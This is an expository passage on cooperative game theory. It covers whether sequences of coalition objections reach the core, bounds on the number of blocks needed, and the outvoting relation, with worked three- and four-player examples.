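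In 1974, Feldman, in *Recontracting Stability*, and Green each gave conditions under which the process converges. According to Serrano and Volij's *Mistakes in Cooperation* (2003), both models assume that the process can start from any feasible allocation and that every coalition has a positive probability of meeting in each period. When a coalition meets, it can keep what it has or use its members' own resources to make all of them better off.

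In Feldman's model, the traders outside the objecting coalition go back to the goods they started with. In Green's, they move to an efficient allocation of their own resources, meaning that none of them can gain without another losing. In both models, the objecting coalition does not control what outsiders get, unlike the pairs in the four-player cycle, who decide which outsider gets the second dollar. But an objection can still make outsiders worse off, so convergence needs a proof because payoffs do not simply rise until nobody can improve on them.

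Neuefeind's *A stochastic bargaining process for n-person games* also appeared in 1974. Herings and Kóczy group it with Green's paper and a later one by Wu as results in which such improvements reach the core either almost surely or approximately.

Serrano and Volij also show that giving every coalition a chance to meet does not guarantee convergence. In their example, three people each own a house and cannot pay one another. Each likes their own house least. Person 1 most wants person 3's house, person 2 most wants person 1's, and person 3 most wants person 2's. A three-way trade would give everyone their favourite house and would be in the core.

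But suppose persons 2 and 3 have already swapped. Person 3 now has their favourite house and would gain nothing from a three-way trade. The only objection is for persons 1 and 2 to swap, which gives person 2 their favourite and sends person 3 back to their own house. Next, persons 1 and 3 swap, and then persons 2 and 3 swap again, which completes the cycle. At every stage someone already has their favourite house, so the three can never all gain by trading together. The three allocations form a closed set that no objection leads out of, so choosing objections at random cannot help.

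If the owners could make payments, the two who would gain from the three-way trade could pay the third a small amount to join. The general guarantee that weak objections can reach a nonempty core also depends on side payments. *The Core as the Set of Eventually Stable Outcomes* (Bhattacharya and Abderrahmane, 2006) shows that this guarantee fails even in hyperplane games, which closely generalize coalitional games to settings without side payments.

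### A learning rule that uses less information

In the processes described so far, a coalition proposes a new allocation. Players can also reach the core by adjusting their demands one at a time. Hamed and Shamma (2023), in *Distributed Learning Dynamics for Coalitional Games*, give each player a current demand, called an aspiration, and keep track of which coalition, if any, the player belongs to. All aspirations are multiples of a small amount δ. Each round works as follows:

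1. The process picks a player at random, and this player picks a random group of others to form a coalition with.
2. The others tell the proposer their aspirations.
3. If the coalition can pay all of these aspirations and the proposer's own plus δ, it forms. The proposer's aspiration rises by δ, and any coalition that loses a member breaks up.
4. If the coalition cannot pay that much, it does not form. The proposer's aspiration falls by δ if the proposer belongs to no coalition and is asking for more than they could get alone. Otherwise it stays the same.

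Each successful proposal resembles a small weak objection, because the proposer gains δ and the other members get what they were already asking for. Unlike allocations, aspirations need not add up to the worth of the grand coalition, and a player without a coalition gradually asks for less.

In the four-player game, suppose δ = 0.1 and the grand coalition has formed with aspirations (0.7, 0.3, 0, 1). Player 3 can propose a coalition to player 2 and raise its own aspiration to 0.1. The grand coalition then breaks up, leaving players 1 and 4 on their own. No smaller coalition can pay player 4 a whole dollar and also meet its other members' aspirations, and the four aspirations now add up to 2.1, more than the grand coalition is worth. If the process picks player 4 next, any proposal player 4 makes will fail and player 4's aspiration will drop to 0.9. In the earlier cycle, by contrast, the objecting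 pairs kept assigning player 4 a whole dollar.

Hamed and Shamma prove that aspirations and coalitions reach a core outcome with probability one whenever the core is nonempty. Here the core is the coalition structure core, so the players may end up in several separate coalitions. The proof assumes that every coalition's worth is a multiple of δ and that some core outcome has only multiples of δ as payoffs.

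The second assumption does not follow from the first. For example, suppose six players are in two groups of three, and any two players from the same group are worth 1. A coalition that contains such a pair from each group is worth 2, except that all six players together are worth 3. The core contains only the payoffs that give each player 0.5, so δ = 1 fits all the worths but excludes the core.

The convergence proof uses a fixed core outcome x*, whose payoffs are multiples of δ, to show that some possible sequence of proposals leads to the core. If a coalition could pay its members more than they are asking for, at least one of them must be asking for less than they get in x*, because otherwise the members' aspirations would already add up to at least the coalition's worth. That member can propose the coalition and raise their aspiration by δ toward x*.

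If no coalition has room for a raise but the total of all aspirations is too high, some player without a coalition must be asking for more than they get in x*. A failed proposal then moves that player's aspiration δ closer to x*. The distance from (0.7, 0.3, 0, 1) to equal shares is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.4, so this part takes at most 14 steps when δ = 0.1.

Once the aspirations are right, it may take a few more proposals to put everyone into a suitable coalition. A player without one proposes their coalition in x*, fails, and lowers their aspiration by δ. The same proposal then succeeds and restores the aspiration. From any state, the probability of this whole sequence is above some fixed positive number, so it eventually occurs. If the core is empty, some change is always possible and the process never settles.

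Hamed and Shamma also simulated the rule with ten agents who form teams to carry out tasks. When some messages about broken coalitions were lost, the convergence guarantee no longer held, but total payoffs rose faster at first. Agents who wrongly believed they were still in a coalition did not lower their aspirations after failed proposals.

It matters that players without a coalition can lower their demands. The "greedy" rule of Montero and Possajennikov, described in the previous section, reaches the core with probability one in convex games but can stop outside it in other games. In one of their examples, two players own right gloves, three own left gloves, and each pair of gloves is worth 1. The only core allocation gives each right-glove owner 1 and the others nothing. But the greedy rule can also stop when every player demands 0.5, because each can find a partner and nobody can get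 more.

Only two of the three left-glove owners can trade at a time. Under the greedy rule, coalitions dissolve after every period, so the owner who misses out has no reason to lower their demand. Under Hamed and Shamma's rule, the two pairs can stay together while the unpaired owner makes a proposal, fails and lowers their demand to 0.4. A right-glove owner can then switch to that player and ask for 0.6.

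Other researchers have changed the greedy process by letting players occasionally experiment or make errors. Newton (2012), in *Recontracting and stochastic stability in cooperative games*, obtains convergence to the core without random errors and without requiring the game to be convex.

### When payoffs can take any value

The proof for finite sets of allocations relies on a smallest probability p of following a path to the core. If payoffs can take any value, there may be no such p. The chance of reaching the core can be positive at every step but shrink so quickly that the process may never get there.

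This can happen in the four-player game. If play starts from (0.5, 0.5, 0, 1), players 2 and 3 can divide their dollar so that player 2 gets 3/4 and player 3 gets 1/4. They give the second dollar to player 1 with probability 1/4, which leads to the core, and otherwise to player 4. If player 4 gets it, player 1 then joins player 3, with player 3 getting 7/8 and player 1 getting 1/8. They give the second dollar to player 2 with probability 1/8, and otherwise to player 4.

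If the process continues this way, the player who was left out always joins the poorer member of the last pair, and both gain. But the smaller share in each new pair is half that in the last, and the chance of moving into the core also halves. These chances are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2, so the probability of ever reaching the core is at most 1/2. It works out to about 0.42. On a finite grid, the shares could not keep shrinking forever.

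In addition, an objection can enter the core only if the objecting coalition takes exactly its worth. It cannot take more, and if it takes less, the new allocation is not in the core. Suppose players 2 and 3 choose their new total at random from all the values between their current total and 1. The probability that they choose exactly 1 is zero. If every coalition chooses this way, the process reaches the core with probability zero, although it may come close.

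Even carefully chosen objections may not reach the core. Herings and Kóczy discuss a three-player game in which players 1 and 2 are worth 1 together, as are players 2 and 3, while every other coalition is worth 0. In the core, player 2 gets the whole unit. Suppose all three start with nothing and objections are strict, meaning that every objector must gain. Player 2 then always has to leave something for a partner, so a finite number of objections can bring player 2's payoff arbitrarily close to 1 but never to 1 itself. A single weak objection can reach 1, because the partner does not have to gain.

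## Three players and a single core allocation

The difference between strict and weak objections matters more in a game that treats all three players alike. Each pair is worth 2, the grand coalition is worth 3, and a single player is worth nothing:

v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0, v(12) = v(13) = v(23) = 2, v(N) = 3.

In a core allocation, any two players must get at least 2 between them. The payoffs add up to 3, so no player can get more than 1, and the core consists of (1, 1, 1) alone. Together, the three pairs are worth exactly twice as much as the grand coalition, and if v(N) were any lower, the core would be empty.

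A pair can object whenever the player it leaves out has more than 1. The pair's excess is that player's payoff minus 1. After the objection, the player left out still has at least 1, since the pair can take no more than 2.

### Endless objections and needless detours

Weak objections can cycle between two allocations. At (1/2, 3/2, 1), players 1 and 3 have 3/2 between them and could get 2 by themselves. If player 3 takes the whole gain, the allocation becomes (1/2, 1, 3/2). Now players 1 and 2 have 3/2 between them, and if player 2 takes the whole gain, the payoffs return to (1/2, 3/2, 1). Player 1 joins both objections but gains nothing. If player 1 took the gain instead, either objection would lead to (1, 1, 1).

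Strict objections cannot cycle here, because with three players that requires an empty core. They can, however, continue forever without repeating an allocation.

| Allocation | Next to object | Excess | Player 1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | {1, 2} | 1 | 1/4 |
| (1/4, 7/4, 1) | {1, 3} | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| (3/8, 1, 13/8) | {1, 2} | 5/8 | 1/16 |
| (7/16, 25/16, 1) | {1, 3} | 9/16 | 1/32 |

After k objections player 1 has 1/2 − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, which approaches 1/2 but never reaches it. The other two players alternate between having exactly 1 and slightly more than 3/2, so the sequence approaches the weak cycle. In the network game, the equal-split objections approached the core because the excesses shrank to zero, whereas here every excess is larger than 1/2.

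The cause is the way the pairs divide their gains. Player 1 gets a quarter of the first excess, a sixth of the second and a tenth of the third. With equal splits, player 1's distance from 1 would halve each time and the allocations would converge to (1, 1, 1). Neither of the other players can object without player 1, but a strict objection requires only that player 1 gain something, however little. (Outvoting permits none of these steps, because each leaves player 1 and the player outside the pair with less than 2 between them.)

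A sequence can also reach the core after a long detour. Kóczy (2002), in *The Core Can Be Accessed in a Bounded Number of Steps*, starts this game from (1/2ᵐ, 2 − 1/2ᵐ, 1) and lets player 1's payoff double at each objection. For m = 3, the path is

(1/8, 15/8, 1) → (1/4, 1, 7/4) → (1/2, 3/2, 1) → (1, 1, 1).

The process always takes exactly m steps, and m can be arbitrarily large. The intermediate steps are unnecessary, because players 1 and 3 could have proposed (1, 1, 1) at the start.

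### A set that strict objections never leave

Every step of Kóczy's path is strict except the last, where player 3 receives 1 both before and after. No choice of proposals could have made the last step strict. Béal and colleagues prove that for every n ≥ 3, there is an n-player game with a nonempty core and an imputation from which strict objections can never reach the core.

Their game extends the one above to n players. The grand coalition is worth n, each coalition of n − 1 players is worth n − 1, and all smaller coalitions are worth 0. The only core allocation gives each player 1, for the same reason as before.

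Let A be the set of imputations at which every player except player 1 has at least 1, and at most one of those players has exactly 1. Since n is at least 3, someone other than player 1 has more than 1, so player 1 has less than 1. The core allocation is therefore not in A. Now suppose a strict objection leads from an allocation x in A to an allocation y.

- The objecting coalition leaves out exactly one player, i, because smaller coalitions are worth nothing and all n players cannot gain at once.
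- Player i is not player 1. Since player 1 has less than 1, the others already have more than n − 1 in total and cannot improve on that by themselves.
- Each member of the coalition other than player 1 had at least 1 at x and gains, so each has more than 1 at y.
- Player i has at least 1 at y, because the coalition can take no more than n − 1.

So at y everyone except player 1 has at least 1, and only player i can have exactly 1. Hence y is in A. Any sequence of strict objections that starts in A therefore stays in A and never reaches the core.

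Weak objections can leave A because a member who has exactly 1 does not have to gain. At (1/2, 3/2, 1), for example, player 3 can keep 1 while player 1 takes the whole excess.

With three players, the imputations that have this problem are easy to identify. If two players have less than 1, they can object with (1, 1, 1) and both gain. At every other imputation outside the core, only one player has less than 1. The other two have at least 1 each, and they cannot both have exactly 1, because the payoffs would then add up to less than 3. The imputation is therefore in A, or in the corresponding set for player 2 or player 3. Together, these three sets cover a third of the triangle formed by all imputations.

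Strict objections can also lead into one of these sets from outside. At (0.5, 0.5, 2), players 1 and 2 could move directly to the core. If they propose (0.6, 1.4, 1) instead, both still gain, but no later sequence of strict objections can reach the core.

Successive objections can still come arbitrarily close to the core. From (0, 3/2, 3/2), players 1 and 3 can propose (0.49, 1, 1.51), and players 1 and 2 can follow with (0.99, 1.01, 1). The theorem rules out only reaching the core. The sequence in the table stays well away from it because of the particular proposals the players make.

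### From a finite path to a bounded one

Sengupta and Sengupta (1996), in *A Property of the Core*, proved that in any game with a nonempty core, every imputation outside the core is linked to one inside it by some finite sequence of weak objections.

Their procedure, as Béal and colleagues describe it, targets one core allocation. At each step a coalition with the largest excess objects, and only its members below their target payoffs share the gain. From (0, 3/2, 3/2), the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} tie for the largest excess, at 1/2. If players 1 and 3 object and player 1 takes the whole gain, the allocation becomes (1/2, 1, 3/2). Players 1 and 2 then object, player 1 again takes the whole gain, and the allocation becomes (1, 1, 1).

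This result answers a common criticism of the core, that it is not always stable. Harsanyi proposed an indirect form of domination, which allows a chain of objections instead of a single objection. By the theorem, if weak objections are allowed, a core allocation indirectly dominates every imputation outside the core. No objection leads out of the core, so core allocations do not indirectly dominate one another. The core is therefore a stable set under indirect domination.

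The theorem does not limit the length of the path, but Kóczy proved that for each game there is a number M such that, whenever weak objections can lead from one imputation to another, they can do so in fewer than M steps. This holds even if the second imputation is outside the core.

The proof shortens long paths by cutting the steps between two similar allocations, as Kóczy and Lauwers do for the minimal dominant set. The two allocations must be in the same class, which means roughly that the same coalitions can object at both. The same players must also belong to all the objecting coalitions that remain.

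In Kóczy's example, the allocations before the path reaches the core alternate between two classes, depending on whether player 2 or player 3 has more than 1. Until just before the last objection, player 1 is the only player in all the remaining pairs. Deleting steps two at a time therefore shortens the path to at most three steps, for any m.

*The Core Can Be Accessed with a Bounded Number of Blocks* (Kóczy 2005) gives a bound that depends only on the number of players. Kóczy (2013) acknowledges that the early bounds were very high and reviews the work that lowered them.

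Yang (2010), in *On the accessibility of the core*, lowered the upper bound on the number of objections needed to reach the core by restricting which objections are allowed. Kóczy (2011), in *On the accessibility of the core (Review)*, explains that the objections lead toward a chosen core allocation, and none may make a coalition that objected earlier worse off. Each coalition can therefore object only once, so there are fewer objections than coalitions that are worth more than their members are worth separately.

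This restriction would stop the weak cycle between (1/2, 3/2, 1) and (1/2, 1, 3/2). Once players 1 and 3 have objected and received a total of 2, later objections must leave them with at least that much, so player 2 can get no more than 1. Player 2 already has 1 when players 1 and 2 object next, and so cannot take any of the gain. If player 1 takes all of it, the result is (1, 1, 1). Under Yang's restriction, every sequence of objections ends in the core, which is a stronger result than showing that some sequence does. But it holds only if the players preserve the gains of earlier coalitions, which ordinary domination does not require.

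The number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of players, n. Béal, Rémila and Solal, in *On the number of blocks required to access the core*, reduced the bound on the number of blocks to n(n − 1)/2. According to Kóczy's review, they choose the smallest coalition with a positive excess to make each objection, breaking ties in size by the largest excess. They also try to give as many players as possible their payoffs in a target core allocation. A step that does not give another player their target payoff creates no new dissatisfied coalitions, which limits how many such steps can occur in a row.

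The same three economists then lowered the bound to n − 1 and proved that no lower bound holds for all games. The table compares these bounds, with Yang's calculated for the largest possible number of relevant coalitions.

| Players | Coalitions of two or more players (Yang) | n(n − 1)/2 | n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 26 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,013 | 45 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,048,555 | 190 | 19 |

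### How to reach the core in n − 1 steps

The proof of the n − 1 bound gives at least one player a core payoff at each step and then leaves that player's payoff alone. From an allocation x outside the core, it works as follows:

1. Choose a coalition S with a positive excess for which some core allocation c gives S exactly its worth, so that c(S) = v(S).
2. Let S object and take v(S), with its members splitting the excess equally. Give every outsider their payoff in c.
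3. Choose one of these outsiders, player i, and fix their payoff at cᵢ.
4. Treat the remaining players as a smaller game, called the reduced game, and repeat.

To show that a suitable coalition always exists, we start with the inequalities x(S) ≥ v(S) that define the core and discard redundant ones until each remaining inequality is necessary. An allocation outside the core violates at least one of the remaining inequalities. Let T be any coalition whose inequality remains. Because that inequality is necessary, some allocation z violates it while satisfying all the others.

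Along the line segment from z to any core allocation, the total for T starts below v(T) and ends at or above it, so at some point it equals v(T). The other inequalities hold at both ends of the segment and therefore everywhere along it, so this point is a core allocation and can serve as c.

This choice makes the payoffs in step 2 add up to v(N). The coalition S takes v(S), which equals c(S), and the players outside S, written N∖S, get c(N∖S), so the total is c(N) = v(N). If every core allocation gave S more than v(S), there would be money left over after S took v(S) and the outsiders got their core payoffs.

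### The reduced game

Once player i has the core payoff cᵢ, the others still need to reach an agreement that no coalition can reject, including coalitions that contain player i. Davis and Maschler's reduced game takes this into account by letting any group of the remaining players hire player i for cᵢ. A group T that is smaller than the whole remaining group can either work without player i or add player i and pay them. Its new worth is the better of the two:

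v′(T) = max{v(T), v(T ∪ {i}) − cᵢ}.

All the remaining players together are worth v(N) − cᵢ, which is what they have left to divide.

The proof needs two facts about this game. First, an allocation in which player i gets cᵢ is in the original core exactly when the other players' payoffs are in the core of the reduced game, because the inequality x(T) ≥ v′(T) combines the core inequalities for T and for T with player i added. Second, the core of the reduced game is not empty, because c is a core allocation and the others' payoffs in c therefore belong to it.

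Every weak objection in the reduced game corresponds to a weak objection in the original game. If T does better without player i, T can object alone in the original game. If T does better by hiring player i, T and player i can object together, with player i getting cᵢ before and after. Only weak domination allows this joint objection, because player i does not gain. An objection that is strict in the reduced game, where player i is absent, may therefore be only weak in the original game.

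Each round uses one objection and removes one player. When only one player remains, the total determines that player's payoff, and the allocation is in the core. The sequence therefore needs at most n − 1 objections. The target c may change between rounds, but a new target must keep the payoffs already fixed.

### The procedure from (0, 3/2, 3/2)

In the three-player game, (1, 1, 1) gives every pair exactly 2, so any pair with a positive excess can be chosen. At (0, 3/2, 3/2), players 1 and 3 are one such pair. Together they have 3/2 and can get 2, so each gains 1/4, and player 2 receives the core payoff of 1. The new allocation is (1/4, 1, 7/4).

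With player 2 fixed at 1, the reduced game for players 1 and 3 is

- v′(1) = max{0, v(12) − 1} = 1
- v′(3) = max{0, v(23) − 1} = 1
- v′(13) = 3 − 1 = 2.

Player 1 has 1/4 but is worth 1 in this game, so player 1 can object alone. The objection raises player 1's payoff to 1 and lowers player 3's from 7/4 to 1. In the original game, players 1 and 2 make this objection together, moving from (1/4, 1, 7/4) to (1, 1, 1), and player 2 gains nothing.

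In this example, the payoffs (1/4, 7/4) are not an imputation of the reduced game, because player 1 could get 1 alone there. Béal and colleagues therefore prove the bound for all allocations, not just imputations. They show separately that no player ever falls below both their starting payoff and what they can get alone in the original game, so a sequence that starts at an imputation consists entirely of imputations.

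The shortest path from (0, 3/2, 3/2) to (1, 1, 1) takes two objections, because any pair that proposed (1, 1, 1) directly would include a player who has 3/2 and would lose 1/2. Similarly, the n-player version can require n − 1 objections. Each objection can reduce the number of players who have more than 1 by at most one, because only the player left out can lose. If player 1 starts with nothing and the other n − 1 players each have 1 + 1/(n − 1), all of the others must come down to 1, which takes at least n − 1 objections.

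With four players, that starting point is (0, 4/3, 4/3, 4/3), and the procedure can lead to the core as follows:

(0, 4/3, 4/3, 4/3) → (1/9, 1, 13/9, 13/9) → (1/3, 1, 1, 5/3) → (1, 1, 1, 1).

The objections leave out players 2, 3 and 4 in turn. After the first objection, fixing player 2's payoff at 1 turns the four-player game into the three-player game of this section. Two of the remaining players can form a coalition with player 2, earn 3 and pay out 1, which leaves them with 2.

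Many games need fewer than n − 1 steps. Laplace Mermoud (2025), in *Attraction of the Core and the Cohesion Flow*, presents the n − 1 result alongside Grabisch and Sudhölter's characterization of the games in which one step is always enough. Even in the three-player game, one weak objection is enough whenever only one player has more than 1. Two are necessary only when two players have more than 1. The imputations from which strict objections can never reach the core are these and the ones at which one player has more than 1 and another has exactly 1.

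### Why players may not take the path

All these bounds are for a path chosen to lead to the core. At (1/4, 1, 7/4), for example, players 1 and 2 can secure another 3/4 between them, and the path requires player 1 to get all of it. Player 2 could equally propose (1/4, 7/4, 1), which gives player 2 the whole gain. Players 1 and 3 could then object, with player 3 taking the whole gain. Each of these steps is a valid weak objection, and they can continue forever.

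The theorem about strict objections implies that any path from an allocation in A to the core has at least one step that includes a player who gains nothing from it. Domination allows a player to join such a step but gives them no reason to do so, particularly if they could ask for part of the gain.

The procedure also selects a coalition whose inequality touches the core and gives each outsider a core payoff. But a real coalition might not know the core's shape and, like the pairs in the four-player game, has no reason to care how the outsiders divide the rest.

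If the players choose at random, the existence of a path is more informative. Suppose they can hold only multiples of 1/2 and every available weak objection is equally likely. From (0, 3/2, 3/2), half of the objections lead to an allocation with payoffs of 1/2, 1 and 3/2 in some order, and half to one with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. The next step is then one of these:

- **Payoffs of 1/2, 1 and 3/2:** there are two objections. One leads to the core, and the other exchanges the payoffs of 1 and 3/2.
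- **Payoffs of 0, 1 and 2:** there are five objections. One leads to the core, two lead to payoffs of 1/2, 1 and 3/2, one leads back to payoffs of 0, 3/2 and 3/2, and one exchanges the payoffs of 1 and 2.

The process reaches the core with probability one, after an average of 25/7 (about 3.6) objections. The shortest path takes two objections. The endless alternation from the start of the section is possible in principle, but it has a 50% chance of ending at each step.

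A finer grid makes each early attempt less likely to succeed. If payoffs can be any multiple of 0.01, players 1 and 2 have 1,325 possible weak objections at (0.5, 1, 1.5), and only one of them leads to the core. Later attempts can be more likely to succeed, because player 1's payoff never falls and any increase in it leaves fewer possible proposals.

### When coalitions can separate

The three-player game also has a path to the coalition structure core under the rule of Kóczy and Lauwers that leaves abandoned partners on their own. In this game, that core contains only (1, 1, 1) with all three players together, because any other partition produces at most 2.

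Béal, Rémila and Solal (2011), in *On the number of blocks required to access the coalition structure core*, prove that reaching the coalition structure core takes at most (n² + 4n)/4 steps. Like Kóczy and Lauwers, they fix a target outcome and reduce the number of players who are overpaid relative to it. In their procedure, however, an objecting coalition uses its gain to raise underpaid members to their target payoffs, starting with those who need the smallest increase. From (0, 3/2, 3/2), the procedure can run as follows.

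| Objecting coalition | Coalitions afterwards | Payoffs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | {1, 3} and {2} | (1/2, 0, 3/2) |
| {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1/2, 3/2) |
| {1, 2} | {1, 2} and {3} | (1, 1, 0) |
| {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) |

Players 2 and 3 are overpaid at the start. Each stops being overpaid when it is left out with nothing, and each then rejoins the grand coalition for less than it had at the start. Player 3 joins the first objection without gaining from it, so this path also depends on weak domination.

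The bound comes from counting these departures and returns. Let p be the number of coalitions in the target partition. If the current payoffs add up to less than the target's total, one of these p coalitions can object. Once it has formed and taken its worth, forming the others does not disturb it, so the total reaches its maximum after at most p such objections.

If the outcome is still outside the coalition structure core, some other coalition can object. Béal and colleagues show that this coalition must leave behind at least one overpaid partner, who then drops to what they can get alone. Restoring the maximum total takes up to p more steps, so each round takes at most p + 1 steps and removes at least one overpaid player.

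When the total is at its maximum, each of the p target coalitions contains someone who is not overpaid, which leaves at most n − p overpaid players. The number of steps is therefore at most

p + (n − p)(p + 1) = (n + 1 − p)(p + 1) − 1.

This bound is largest when p is about half of n, where it equals (n² + 4n)/4, rounded down if n is odd. For ten players the bound is 35 steps, compared with 9 for the ordinary core. If the target partition is the grand coalition alone, p is 1 and the bound is 2n − 1, which is 5 steps in the three-player game.

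The table takes four steps, but three are enough. After players 1 and 3 form a pair, players 1 and 2 can immediately form another and take 1 each, and then all three can reunite at (1, 1, 1). Two steps are not enough, because the last objection must come from the grand coalition, which can agree on (1, 1, 1) only if nobody already has more than 1. Any single objection from (0, 3/2, 3/2) leaves player 1's partner with at least 3/2. The bound of n − 1 therefore does not carry over to this rule.

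Béal, Rémila and Solal (2013), in *Accessibility and stability of the coalition structure core*, keep the quadratic bound and add a condition under which one step is always enough. In their 2011 paper, they doubted that any linear bound would hold for all games with a nonempty coalition structure core.

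## Outvoting, a stricter relation that cannot cycle

In the strict cycles described so far, each objection satisfies one coalition but leaves another with less than its worth. In the four-player game, for example, players 2 and 3 take their dollar and leave player 1 with nothing, so player 1 is willing to join the next objection. Outvoting is a form of strict domination that excludes such proposals. Every member of the objecting coalition must still gain, but the new allocation must also satisfy every relevant coalition that includes an outsider.

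### A theorem that failed

The idea came from work on a different question, which was which games have a stable core. According to Shellshear (2007), in *On Core Stability and Extendability*, Gillies gave a condition in 1959, but it could not be checked directly from the worths of the coalitions. Kulakovskaya (1971), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the coincidence of core and solution*, gave one that could. This was a three-page note in Russian from Leningrad State University, and Leonid Kantorovich, a founder of linear programming, presented it to the journal of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

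Kulakovskaya sorted the imputations outside the core by which coalitions get less than their worth. For each set of coalitions that can all get less than their worth at once, the theorem requires at least one of them to be "strong" and one of two inequalities to hold. A coalition S is strong if some allocation gives S no more than its worth and gives every coalition that includes a player outside S at least its worth.

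Shellshear shows with a three-player game that the theorem is false. The grand coalition is worth 2, each pair is worth 1, and a single player is worth nothing. At (0, 0.5, 1.5), the only coalition that gets less than its worth is the pair of players 1 and 2, which is a strong coalition because of the allocation (0.5, 0.5, 1). When only one strong coalition gets less than its worth, most of the terms in the inequalities cancel. In this game, they reduce to requiring that 2 > 2 or 0 ≥ 2. Neither is true, so the theorem implies that the core is not stable. But the game is convex, so its core is stable. For example, the core allocation (0.25, 0.75, 1) strictly dominates (0, 0.5, 1.5).

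Kulakovskaya finished a doctoral thesis on the subject in 1973 and died in 1996, and the work went almost unnoticed. Grabisch and Sudhölter later returned to it. Sudhölter had found a counterexample to the published theorem and, with Natalia Naumova's help, obtained an English translation of about 35 pages of the thesis. The proof uses a duality argument twice, and Grabisch and Sudhölter believe the second use was not careful enough.

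They kept the thesis's basic idea of strengthening domination until it became transitive without changing which games have a stable core. They changed the list of coalitions that the new relation protects and rebuilt most of the rest. The result was a correct test for a stable core that takes finitely many steps.

### The definition

An allocation y outvotes an allocation x via a relevant coalition S if

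1. y strictly dominates x via S, and
2. y(T) ≥ v(T) for every relevant coalition T that is not contained in S.

A coalition not contained in S includes at least one outsider, so the second condition means that no relevant coalition with an outsider has reason to object to y. Coalitions made up entirely of members of S may still get less than their worth.

In the four-player game, players 2 and 3 strictly dominate (0.7, 0.3, 0, 1) with (0, 0.7, 0.3, 1). They do not outvote it with this proposal, because players 1 and 2 would have only 0.7 between them and players 1 and 3 only 0.3, although each of these pairs is worth 1. Players 2 and 3 can outvote the same allocation with (1, 0.7, 0.3, 0), which is in the core and gives them the same payoffs as their first proposal.

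The second condition still lets outsiders lose. In the allowed proposal, player 4's payoff drops from 1 to 0, and player 4 has no valid complaint under the definition because no coalition with player 4 can do better without the others.

If every coalition is relevant, outvoting never creates a new dissatisfied coalition. Coalitions with a member outside S get at least their worth, and those inside S get more than before. Laplace Mermoud uses this to show that outvoting never increases a measure of total dissatisfaction.

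### Which coalitions are relevant

The simplest choice is to count every coalition except N as relevant. Grabisch and Sudhölter also allow shorter lists, which make their test for a stable core quicker to carry out. For a game with a nonempty core, they require the following:

- For each relevant coalition, some core allocation gives it exactly its worth.
- Any allocation that gives every relevant coalition at least its worth is in the core.
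- The list includes every coalition S, other than N, for which some core allocation gives S exactly its worth and gives every smaller coalition inside S more than its worth.

In the network game, where v(12) = v(13) = 8, v(23) = 4 and v(N) = 12, these conditions leave only one possible list, which contains every coalition except N and player 1 alone. The first condition excludes player 1 alone because that coalition is worth nothing, while player 1 gets at least 4 in every core allocation. The third condition includes all the others.

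The results below need only the second and third conditions. The list of all coalitions except N always meets both, and the examples use that list.

### Why outvoting cannot cycle

Suppose y outvotes x via S, and z then outvotes y via T. Since T gains from the second step and can afford its part of z,

y(T) < z(T) ≤ v(T),

so T has less than its worth at y. But y gives every relevant coalition that includes someone outside S at least its worth. Therefore T must be contained in S.

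Every member of T also belongs to S, so they all gain in both steps and get more in z than in x. T can achieve its members' part of z on its own, and z gives every relevant coalition not contained in T at least its worth. So z outvotes x via T, and outvoting is therefore transitive.

If outvoting had a cycle, transitivity would imply that some allocation outvotes itself. This is impossible because an allocation cannot give any player more than it already gives them.

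The four-player game shows how the objecting coalitions shrink. Suppose player 1 has both dollars. Players 2, 3 and 4 can outvote this allocation and take 0.2 each, after which players 2 and 3 can outvote the result:

(2, 0, 0, 0) → (1.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) → (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0).

Player 4 gains at the first step and loses that gain at the second, but cannot find a partner for another objection. Players 2 and 3 gain at both steps, so they could have outvoted the first allocation directly with the last one.

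Under ordinary domination, by contrast, the coalition that objects next can include someone the last objection left out, as happens throughout the four-player cycle.

A sequence of objections can continue forever even though outvoting is transitive. For example, a coalition can keep claiming half of what it could still gain, and each step can satisfy the definition. But the coalitions can only shrink and there are finitely many of them, so the same coalition must eventually make every objection in an endless sequence. After that, nothing reverses its members' gains, and the allocations fail to settle only in the sense that the players never take all of what is available.

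### Maximal allocations

Grabisch and Sudhölter call an allocation maximal if no other allocation outvotes it. Every core allocation is maximal, because nothing dominates it. Whether any allocation outside the core is also maximal depends on whether the core is stable.

The reason is that a core allocation y outvotes x exactly when it dominates x. If y outvotes x, it also dominates x by definition. Now suppose y dominates x, and let S be a smallest coalition via which it does so. Every smaller coalition inside S must get more than its worth in y, because its members all gain and y would otherwise dominate x via that coalition, contradicting the choice of S. S itself gets exactly its worth, because domination via S requires that it get no more and a core allocation gives it no less. The third condition on the list therefore makes S relevant. Since y also gives every other coalition at least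 its worth, y outvotes x via S.

The other step is to show that in a game with a nonempty core, every allocation x that is not maximal has a maximal allocation that outvotes it. The proof finds one as follows:

1. Among the coalitions via which something outvotes x, choose a coalition P that contains no smaller one of this kind. Let y be an allocation that outvotes x via P.
2. Consider all allocations that give each member of P at least as much as y does, give P no more than v(P), and give every relevant coalition that includes someone outside P at least its worth. All of them outvote x via P.
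3. From these, choose an allocation z that gives P as large a total as possible.

If some allocation outvoted z via a coalition Q, then Q would be contained in P, and by transitivity the same allocation would outvote x via Q. Q would then have to equal P because of how we chose P. The new allocation would therefore meet all the conditions in step 2 and give P a larger total than z does. This contradicts the choice of z, so z is maximal.

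Step 3 works only if the set of allocations in step 2 is bounded. If it were unbounded, one could move forever in some direction without reducing the total of any relevant coalition. Moving in that direction from a core allocation would then never leave the core, which is impossible because the core is bounded.

It follows that the maximal allocations are exactly the core allocations if and only if the core is stable. If the two sets are the same, every allocation outside the core is outvoted by some maximal allocation. That maximal allocation is in the core and dominates the one it outvotes, so the core is stable. Conversely, if the core is stable, every imputation outside it is dominated, and therefore outvoted, by some core allocation, so no such imputation is maximal.

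This last argument also has to cover allocations that give a player less than they can get alone. Gillies showed that if a game has a stable core, then for each player some core allocation gives that player exactly their individual worth. That allocation dominates any allocation that gives the player less.

The four-player game has a stable core, so its maximal allocations are exactly its core allocations. Outvoting therefore removes the cycle in that game without adding any stopping points outside the core.

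### Three players and pairs of equal worth

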